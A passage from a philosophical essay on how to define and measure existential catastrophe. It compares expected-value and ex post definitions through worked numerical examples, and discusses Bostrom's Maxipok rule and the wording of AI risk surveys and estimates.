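At a threshold of 50%, there is no determinate answer about whether the takeover is a catastrophe. At a threshold of 40%, it is a catastrophe on both sets of probabilities, so the verdict is clear even though the probabilities are uncertain.

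Working out the two ranges separately and then comparing them would be a mistake, because it can combine views that the evidence may not support holding together. Expected value is between 82 and 95.5 before the takeover and between 37 and 55 after it. The smallest loss these ranges allow is 33%, from 82 to 55, but that figure combines the pessimist's view of the world before the takeover with the optimist's view of the world after it.

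### A small chance of a vast future

Small differences in probability often don't matter. Whether the chance of escape in Example B is 1% or 5%, the takeover removes more than 80% of expected value. Small differences matter much more when most of the expected value comes from an outcome that will probably never happen.

Suppose the future will probably be worth 100 but has a small chance of being worth 1,000,000, perhaps because humanity might settle the galaxy. An event then removes this chance and changes nothing else.

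| Chance of the vast future | Expected value before | Expected value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,099 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,099.9 | 100 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 199.99 | 100 | just under 50% |
| 0.001% | 110 | 100 | 9% |

Somebody who puts the chance at one in a thousand and somebody who puts it at one in ten thousand agree that the vast future almost certainly won't happen. But at a threshold of one half, only the first thinks that losing the chance is an existential catastrophe. If the likely future is worth L and the vast one V, losing a chance p of the vast one counts whenever

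**p × (V − L) > L.**

With these values, p must be just over one in ten thousand. If the vast future were worth a billion instead of a million, a chance just over one in ten million would be enough. It is hard to see what evidence could distinguish chances this small.

A remote chance of vast value can also make a terrible event look minor. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of reaching the vast future, and a disease will kill everyone unless humanity has the rare abilities that would also have taken it there. The chance of extinction is then 99%, but expected value falls only from 10,099 to 10,000. The expected-value definition therefore doesn't count the disease as an existential catastrophe, even though it does count the extinction that the disease will almost certainly cause.

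A commenter in the Cotton-Barratt and Ord thread objected to relying on expected value because an unlikely but very valuable outcome can account for most of the expected value. An event that rules out such an outcome then removes a lot of expected value, but the commenter was not sure that this should be called a catastrophe, since people might carry on with the lives they were already likely to have and never notice the loss.

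Someone replied that this was the case Bostrom had in mind. Humanity has a small chance of colonising the galaxy and beyond, much of the expected value depends on that chance, and an event that removed it would be a catastrophe.

The reply shows that many users of the term want this verdict, but it doesn't show how small the chance can be. The definition gives the reply's answer if the chance is 1% and the commenter's if it is 0.001%, and neither gave a figure.

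One way to limit the influence of remote chances is to cap how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives. They write that, by common-sense intuition, people should not give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction, however good that future would be. Someone who shares this intuition and maximises expected value must think that the best possible future is at most 1,000 times as good as the utopia. If the utopia is the likely future, a chance of one in a thousand or less can therefore contribute at most about half of the expected value.

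### When the expected value doesn't exist

Without such a limit, the expected value of the future may not exist at all. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, introduces the problem with the Pasadena game, which two other philosophers invented in 2004. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes one toss, the outcome is worth 2. If it takes two, it is worth −2, and if it takes three, 8/3. The values go on growing and changing sign. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series

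1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Adding the terms in this order gives about 0.69, but other orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value.

Wilkinson argues that the real future may be similar. He assumes that a life matters equally whenever it is lived, and that an outcome's value is the sum of the values of the lives in it. Suppose that life eventually spreads to clusters of planets so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found a new one, and it is at least as likely to found one as to die out. The more clusters there are, the less likely they are to all die out. Their total lifetime is always finite, but extremely large totals remain fairly probable. The lives in them may be good or bad on average.

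He approximates the result with what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is

**p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)**

for some positive constants a and b. For large values, doubling v divides its density by about 2.8, so v multiplied by its density falls only by a factor of about 1.4. This is too slow for the average to settle down. The good outcomes contribute an infinite positive amount and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, and the difference between the two is undefined.

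The model is speculative, and growth of this kind may be physically impossible. Wilkinson replies that we don't know it is impossible, and that mixing the Aquila game with other prospects, at any probability above zero, leaves their overall expected value undefined too. If so, both sides of the definition's formula are undefined, and not even extinction qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

### Putting another measure in its place

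Greaves advises readers who reject expected value to substitute another measure. But the substitute must do more than rank prospects, because the definition depends on the fraction of value that an event removes.

Relative Expectation Theory, one of the alternatives Wilkinson considers, compares two prospects by lining up their outcomes from worst to best and averaging the differences. If a war makes every outcome of an Aquila game worse by 5, this theory gives a loss of 5. However, it can't compare the Aquila game with extinction, so that loss can't be measured against the loss from extinction.

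Wilkinson's own proposal, Invariant Value Theory, cuts off equally probable slices of the best and worst outcomes, calculates the expected value of the rest, and takes the limit as the slices shrink to nothing. If good and bad futures balance exactly, the result is 0, the same as for extinction. If good futures are more probable, Wilkinson (2022) concludes in an earlier working paper, *The unexpected value of the future*, that the difference between survival and extinction is infinite. No finite loss is then any fraction of that difference. An event that halves the chance of survival causes an infinite loss, but half of the baseline is also infinite.

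We could try to calculate the fraction of value lost before the slices shrink to nothing. For this kind of future, halving the chance of survival removes 75% of the value. If we instead cut off outcomes above a fixed size, as a rival theory does, it removes only 50%. The figures differ because making the good futures less probable also changes which outcomes fall in the top slice. If a catastrophe must remove more than half the value, the event qualifies on the first method but not on the second. Wilkinson doesn't need a fraction to rank choices, which is his aim.

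Another option is to give very large values less weight. Wilkinson points out that the Aquila game then has a well-defined average, provided that extreme values are shrunk enough. The square root, his illustration, doesn't shrink them quite enough, but the cube root does, with the sign kept for negative values. He prefers to keep expected value and extend it, but this option does let us calculate the fraction of value lost. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of the vast future, the likely future now scores about 4.64 and the vast one 100. The average is 0.99 × 4.64 + 0.01 × 100, or about 5.6. Losing the chance of the vast future lowers it to 4.64, a loss of about 17% instead of 99%.

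The loss also depends on where we set the zero. If extinction is worth 100 instead of 0, and the other values rise by the same amount, taking cube roots gives a loss of about 44%. The extinction baseline was supposed to make the choice of zero irrelevant, but it does so only if equal differences in value keep equal weight. Greaves's substitution can work, but it requires choosing a measure that gives fractions, fixing its zero and probably reconsidering the threshold.

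### When survival may be no better than extinction

A finite, well-defined expected value can still cause problems for the definition if it is close to the value of extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the threshold is one half, and the future will be either good, worth 100, or full of misery, worth −100.

| Chance of a good future | Expected value | Loss needed for a catastrophe | Does extinction count? |
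|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | more than 40 | Yes |
| 50.5% | 1 | more than 0.5 | Yes |
| 50% | 0 | more than 0 | No |
| 49% | −2 | more than −1 | No |

An event that lowers the chance of a good future by 0.3 percentage points removes less than 1% of the expected value in the first row. In the second row, it removes 0.6 of an expected value of 1, so it is an existential catastrophe. In the third row, any loss, however small, is an existential catastrophe. In the last row, even an event that slightly improves the future counts as one, although extinction doesn't.

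Whether the future's expected value is clearly positive is unsettled. Sentience Institute, in an essay on human survival and expansion into space, points out that prioritizing extinction risks assumes this value is highly positive. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks whether and to what extent humanity's continued existence is desirable.

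*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that people may know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad. Estimates of its value assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years, yet the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declined towards chance within five years. If people are completely ignorant, the paper argues, they should treat good and bad futures of equal size as equally probable, which lowers the distant future's expected value from 10²⁸ or more to zero. The paper concludes that complete ignorance is plausible and that a weaker form, which calls for only some adjustment, is probable.

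Even on the strong form, the baseline doesn't quite reach zero, because the near future still has value. Suppose the near future is worth 1, and a war would destroy 60% of that value with no predictable effect afterwards. For someone who expects the distant future to be worth 0, the war removes 60% of expected value and is an existential catastrophe. For someone who expects the distant future to be worth 1,000, it removes only about 0.06%. These two people can agree about everything the war would do and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

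Complete ignorance may not justify equal probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about the distant future might instead have an imprecise credence, such as 40% to 60%, that it will be good. In the example with values of 100 and −100, expected value then ranges from −20 to 20. Whether extinction is a catastrophe is therefore indeterminate, because the evidence doesn't settle whether it would be a loss.

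Greaves thinks that people who doubt that extinction would be very bad should choose another benchmark based on the reason for their doubt. If the reason is the harm that humans do to other animals, the benchmark could be the value of human lives alone. Suppose human lives are worth 100 and the harm to animals is worth −100. A dictatorship that lowers the value of human lives to 10 and leaves the harm to animals unchanged removes 90% of the benchmark, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction causes no overall loss, so it doesn't count, which is the right result for someone with this view. But this benchmark doesn't help people who are unsure whether human lives themselves will be good.

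### Hidden assumptions

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think that abstract definitions of existential risk hide assumptions that many people would reject. They call the dominant approach "techno-utopian" because it combines total utilitarianism with hopes for enhanced, posthuman beings and an overriding concern for the long-term future. They point out that Bostrom's definition counts a nuclear war that kills everyone as an existential catastrophe, but also a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress.

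The expected-value definition doesn't specify what is valuable, so in theory it avoids this commitment. Cremer and Kemp reply that writers still tend to have the techno-utopian vision in mind, and that readers can more easily challenge values that an author states openly, as Bostrom does. They also find the definitions too ambiguous for rigorous risk assessment, because they leave open how large a loss must be and how likely it must be to last.

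Their complaint applies to probabilities as well as values. Suppose the billion years without progress are worth 100, a technological future would be worth 1,000,000, and an existential catastrophe is the loss of more than half of expected value. Anyone who calls the loss of that future an existential catastrophe is then making two claims that the term itself doesn't state: that the future would be 10,000 times as good, and that it had a chance of more than one in ten thousand.

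The best reply is that a definition covering more than extinction can't avoid such judgements. Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody can identify a dystopia without deciding what is valuable. One of the report's authors conceded in the LessWrong thread that a definition based on extinction avoids the problem, and counted this in its favour, but it leaves out permanent dictatorships. Greaves, who doesn't discuss Cremer and Kemp, says that people with different values can either agree on which events count and disagree about how bad they are, or agree on how bad an event must be and disagree about which events qualify. She finds neither option clearly better for discussion. She also suggests that scientists can study particular events, such as a lock-in, without using the evaluative term.

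This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't justify using the definition without stating one's values, probabilities and threshold. Once people state these, a critic can accept the arithmetic but reject a particular number.

Cremer and Kemp would go further and separate the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophes from the ethics of both. They suggest starting the ethics with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. They expect wide agreement that extinction is also bad, but not on why. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future lives. The definition's baseline is a *painless* extinction, so on a view like hers the baseline loss may be close to zero. A painful extinction would then count as an existential catastrophe,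 but so would many much smaller disasters.

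## What a probability of existential catastrophe measures

People who agree on every value and every probability can still give different figures for existential risk, because the figure depends on what they count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who says the risk is 20% may mean a 20% chance of a ruined future, or a 20% chance that humanity's prospects will collapse at some point, even if they later recover.

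### Three figures for the same prospects

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dictatorship takes over the world. If it does, people have a 10% chance of overthrowing it, after which humanity flourishes. A flourishing future is still worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship 10, and nothing else can go wrong. The chance of a permanent dictatorship is therefore 18%, and the expected value is 0.82 × 100 + 0.18 × 10 = 83.8.

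On the ex post definition, the existential risk is 18%, because that is the probability that humanity actually loses most of the future's value. On the expected-value definition, with a threshold of one half, the risk is 20%, because the takeover lowers expected value from 83.8 to 19, a loss of 77%, and so counts even if people later escape. A third figure, the expected share of value lost, is 16.2% (an 18% chance of losing 90%).

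The first two figures depend on the threshold and the third doesn't:

| Threshold | Ex post risk | Probability of a large fall | Expected number of large falls | Expected share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18% | 20% | 0.38 | 16.2% |
| 50% | 18% | 20% | 0.20 | 16.2% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0 | 16.2% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 16.2% |

In the top row, losing the last hope of overthrowing the regime reduces expected value from 19 to 10, a loss of 47%, so it counts as a second catastrophe, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intended. The first catastrophe has a probability of 20% and the second 18%, so the expected number of catastrophes is 0.38.

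Subtracting a risk from one gives the chance that things will go well if the risk is the ex post figure, but not if it counts falls in expected value. With the ex post figure, the result is 82%, the share of cases in which humanity flourishes. With the 20% probability of a fall in expected value, the result is 80%, which leaves out the 2% of cases in which people overthrow the regime. The 0.38 figure is an expected number of catastrophes, which can be greater than one, so subtracting it from one doesn't give a probability.

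The gap can be much larger. With the two rival factions described earlier, a permanent dictatorship was 95% likely, but neither faction's takeover removed half of the expected value. The probability of a large fall in expected value was therefore zero, even though the chance of a good future was only 5%. The opposite happens when most of the expected value comes from a remote possibility. Suppose a single event will settle whether the future is worth 100 or a million, and the chance of a million is one in a thousand. There is then a 99.9% chance of losing 91% of the expected value. Someone could truthfully report a 99.9% risk of existential catastrophe while being certain that the future will be worth at least 100.

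The expected share lost avoids both problems, but we can infer little from it about how the loss might come about. An expected loss of 16.2% could mean that humanity will certainly lose 16.2% of the future's value, in which case the ex post risk is zero. It could also mean a 32.4% chance of losing half, the highest probability of losing half or more that an average of 16.2% allows.

The ex post risk, the probability of a large fall and the expected share lost are equal when the only danger is sudden, irreversible extinction. If extinction has a probability of 20% and humanity otherwise flourishes, all three are 20%. They differ when people can recover, when some value survives, or when the loss comes in stages.

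### How likely a large fall can be

Because a person's possible later expected values must average out to their present one, a high expected value leaves little room for a large fall. The exact limit follows in a few steps. Let M be the value of the best possible future, v the present expected value, and q the probability that expected value will ever fall by at least the fraction α of v. If it does fall that far, it is then at most (1 − α)v. If it never does, the future is worth at most M. The average of the two cases must equal v, so

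**v ≤ q(1 − α)v + (1 − q)M**

and rearranging gives

**q ≤ (M − v) / (M − (1 − α)v).**

With M = 100, v = 83.8 and α = 0.5, the upper limit on the probability is 16.2 / 58.1, or about 28%. The probability would reach this limit only if the catastrophe reduced expected value to exactly 41.9 and the value were certain to be 100 in every other case. The takeover has a lower probability because it reduces expected value further, to 19, which makes its probability 16.2 / (100 − 19), or exactly 20%.

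A reader of Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applied the same reasoning to credences. A credence of 30% has a probability of at most (1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.2), or 7/8, of falling to 20%, and a credence of 20% has a probability of at most 2/3 of rising to 30%. Someone whose credence is 30% should therefore give a probability of at most about half a percent to it falling to 20% and returning to 30% ten times.

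The same limit applies to a series of catastrophes and recoveries. If expected value is 80 and no future is worse than extinction, the probability that it falls to 30 is at most 2/7, and the probability that it then returns to 80 is at most 3/8. The chance of both is therefore at most 11%, and the chance of two such cycles in a row is at most about 1%. A forecaster who predicts many such reversals is not updating consistently.

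The limit can also be used to check other people's estimates. Anyone who thinks it at least 50% likely that humanity will lose half of its present expected value must put that present value at no more than two thirds of M. Someone who gave this estimate and also expected the future to be almost as good as possible would contradict themselves.

All of this depends on several assumptions:

- The evaluator updates by conditioning and expects to keep doing so. Objective chances meet this requirement automatically.
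- The best possible future has a finite value, and the evaluator knows roughly what it is. If M is a million and v is 1,100, the limit is over 99.9%, which rules out almost nothing.
- The loss is a fraction of *present* expected value. The definition compares expected value just before and just after an event, so a fall from 95 to 47 counts, although 47 is more than half of 83.8.
- The zero of the scale stays at extinction today. If it moves forward with time, the comet on humanity's last day counts as a total loss, and nothing limits how probable that is.

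Dropping the third assumption raises the limit only a little. Suppose expected value rises gradually from v, and each small gain carries a small risk of a large fall. To gain d when expected value is m, people must accept a chance of about d/(αm) of losing αm. The chance of reaching M without a fall is (v/M)^(1/α), so the limit becomes 1 − 0.838², or about 30%.

The first assumption matters more, because Greaves's preferred definition doesn't track how probabilities change over time. In the earlier example of a resistance movement with good informants, expected value was about 99.4, so the chance of a large fall could be at most about 1%, but imaging on the public's evidence gave an existential risk of about 28%. A risk estimate based on imaging can therefore be far higher than any consistent person's chance of seeing their expectations halved.

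### What the questions ask

People who publish estimates rarely say which of these quantities they are measuring, so readers have to infer it from the wording. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", the first as a result of too little technical research on AI safety and the second as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

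Both questions are ex post, because they concern how valuable the future *will* be. If the dictatorship in the worked example resulted from too little research, the answer to the first question would be 18%, since a takeover that people later reverse does not make the whole future drastically worse. Someone who answered 20% would be using the expected-value definition.

The answer also depends on what "could have been" refers to. According to a note to the first question, the comparison was with a similar world that had put a huge effort into safety research, such as ten thousand well-coordinated researchers working for 200 years, rather than with a world in which God had handed over a perfect program. If the comparison were with the perfect program, and that program would have produced a future worth 1,000, then even a flourishing future worth 100 would be a 90% loss, and the probability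 of a drastic shortfall would be 100% instead of 18%.

The second question left more room for interpretation. One respondent asked whether the baseline was a world in which AI systems somehow did what people wanted or one in which humanity had made a serious effort to solve the problem. Another found "drastically less than it could have been" confusing because it could describe either a ruined world or a wonderful future that might have been far better still. This respondent compromised by giving a number between the answers to two separate questions.

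In the online discussion of the survey, a reader asked how large a loss had to be to count as drastic. Bensinger would have counted a loss of 10%, while others thought most people meant the loss of nearly everything. The reader suggested that the survey either state a percentage or ask for the expected fraction of the future's value lost. Bensinger agreed that a number would have been better, but said the vagueness hardly matters to someone who thinks AI failures almost always destroy 98% or more of the future's value.

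That defence works when there are no intermediate outcomes. In the worked example, every threshold below 90% gives the same ex post risk. But suppose that 30 of the 82 percentage points assigned to flourishing go to a future worth 80. Someone who calls a 10% loss drastic should now answer 48%, while someone who requires a 50% loss should still answer 18%. If the question asks for the expected fraction lost, both should answer 22.2%. They would still have to agree on the baseline for the loss, since a fraction of 100 and the same fraction of 1,000 are different amounts.

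Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the risk by assigning probabilities to six premises in turn. It defines existential catastrophe in terms of potential, starting from Ord's definition in *The Precipice*. Later it loosely describes an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilisation could realistically develop. The last premise is that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe.

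The meaning of a probability for this premise depends on the definition of existential catastrophe. Suppose somebody thinks that a world run by such systems has an 80% chance of being worthless and a 20% chance of being worth 100, and that humanity would otherwise certainly flourish. On the ex post definition, the premise has a probability of 80%. On the expected-value definition, disempowerment lowers expected value from 100 to 20, so the premise is true if the threshold is a loss of half the expected value. If the chance of a worthless world is 40% instead, the ex post probability is 40%, but expected value falls by only 40%, so the premise is false on the expected-value definition. If the first five premises together have a probability of 10%, the final estimate in the first case is 8% on the ex post definition and 10% on the expected-value definition. In the second case, the estimates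 are 4% and zero, respectively.

On the expected-value definition, then, a probability of 80% for the last premise would express doubt about one's own probabilities, as Carlsmith notices in a footnote. With subjective probabilities, a claim about the premise might amount to "I'm at 50% credence that my credence is above 90%", which is an odd thing to be unsure of. It would make more sense to have a 50% credence that six months of thought would lead to a credence above 90%. He also raises the problem of bad news, such as learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought. He leaves the definition open and invites readers to substitute their own, so those who do may need to change the probability too.

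### Bostrom's rule

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule assumes that a catastrophe is something an outcome either contains or lacks. This fits the ex post definition well, but it fits the expected-value definition less well, because expected value can fall on the way to an excellent outcome.

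In the worked example the ex post version of the rule is exactly right. The future is worth either 100 or 10, so if r is the ex post risk, expected value is 100 − 90r. Reducing r and raising expected value are the same thing. If catastrophes are large falls in expected value, the rule can fail even in this simple world. Suppose people can afford only one of two policies. Prevention lowers the chance of a takeover from 20% to 15%. Preparation leaves that chance alone but raises the chance of overthrowing the regime from 10% to 35%, perhaps by hiding supplies and radios for a future resistance. With a threshold of one half, the results are as follows:

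| | Ex post risk | Probability of a large fall | Expected number of large falls | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18% | 20% | 0.20 | 83.8 |
| Prevention | 13.5% | 15% | 0.15 | 87.85 |
| Preparation | 13% | 20% | 0.33 | 88.3 |

Preparation is slightly better than prevention by both ex post risk and expected value. But someone who minimises the probability of a large fall will choose prevention and see no benefit in preparation. Someone who minimises the expected number of falls will think preparation is worse than doing nothing, because it gives people under the regime enough hope that losing that hope counts as a second catastrophe.

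The rule does even worse after a takeover, because every possible history then contains an existential catastrophe and no choice can produce an OK outcome. If the rule counts only catastrophes still to come, it can favor not trying to escape. Suppose the 10% chance of escape consists of a 20% chance that people will attempt an uprising and a 50% chance that the attempt will succeed. If they decide against it, expected value falls from 19 to 10, a loss of 47%, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. If they go ahead, expected value rises to 55, and there is a 50% chance that it then falls to 10, which is an existential catastrophe. The rule therefore favors not trying, even though an uprising is their only chance of a flourishing future.

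Cotton-Barratt and Ord have a partial answer, because they also conclude from their definition that people should seek existential eucatastrophes. The uprising offers a very large gain as well as a risk of a large loss. But to decide whether the gain is worth the risk, people must weigh the size and probability of each, which means comparing expected values directly instead of counting catastrophes and eucatastrophes.

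MacAskill and Assadi criticise the rule for a different reason, which applies to either definition. They imagine that advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk but make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Under Bostrom's rule, we should choose the government, since it raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 99% to 100%. But if the future is worth 100 without extinction or the government, expected value falls from 99 to 95. This loss doesn't change what the rule implies, because it is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

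They divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, measured from the value of a catastrophe. If x is the action and b is a baseline in which people waste their resources, the change in expected value is

**(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).**

The first part comes from changing the risk and the second from improving the futures without a catastrophe. For the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the total is −4.

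This division also works only if catastrophes are outcomes. Under the ex post definition, the preparation policy raises P from 82% to 87% and K is 90, so the whole gain of 4.5 comes from reducing risk. If a catastrophe is instead a large fall in expected value, P stays at 80% and the future without a takeover is no better than before, so both parts are zero. The calculation then omits the gain of 4.5, because it comes entirely from futures in which a catastrophe happens and people recover.

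Bostrom thought that the concept of existential risk was most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule needs a strong version of this claim, that almost no futures lie in between and no action can lead to one. In the comments on *Against Maxipok* (2026), a summary of their argument, one reader replied that this requirement was too strong. Bostrom offered the rule as at best a rule of thumb, the reader argued, so one should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. The reader found a weaker claim plausible, that most lock-ins which lead away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value that would otherwise have been possible. If so, most of these lock-ins would already be existential catastrophes, and the world government would be an exception.

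This is a reasonable defence of the ex post rule, but it doesn't work for the version based on falls in expected value. That version leads to bad advice about the uprising even though every future is either very good or very bad.

MacAskill and Assadi would replace the focus on existential catastrophe with a wider category of "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The world government and the uprising both qualify. However, another reader of the summary pointed out that Bostrom's rule is easier to coordinate around, because rival governments might agree not to end the world even if they could never agree on which values to lock in. The ex post version keeps much of this advantage, at least for extinction. If the rule instead required governments to prevent large falls in expected value, they would also have to agree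 on how likely each possible future was before they could tell whether anyone had broken it.
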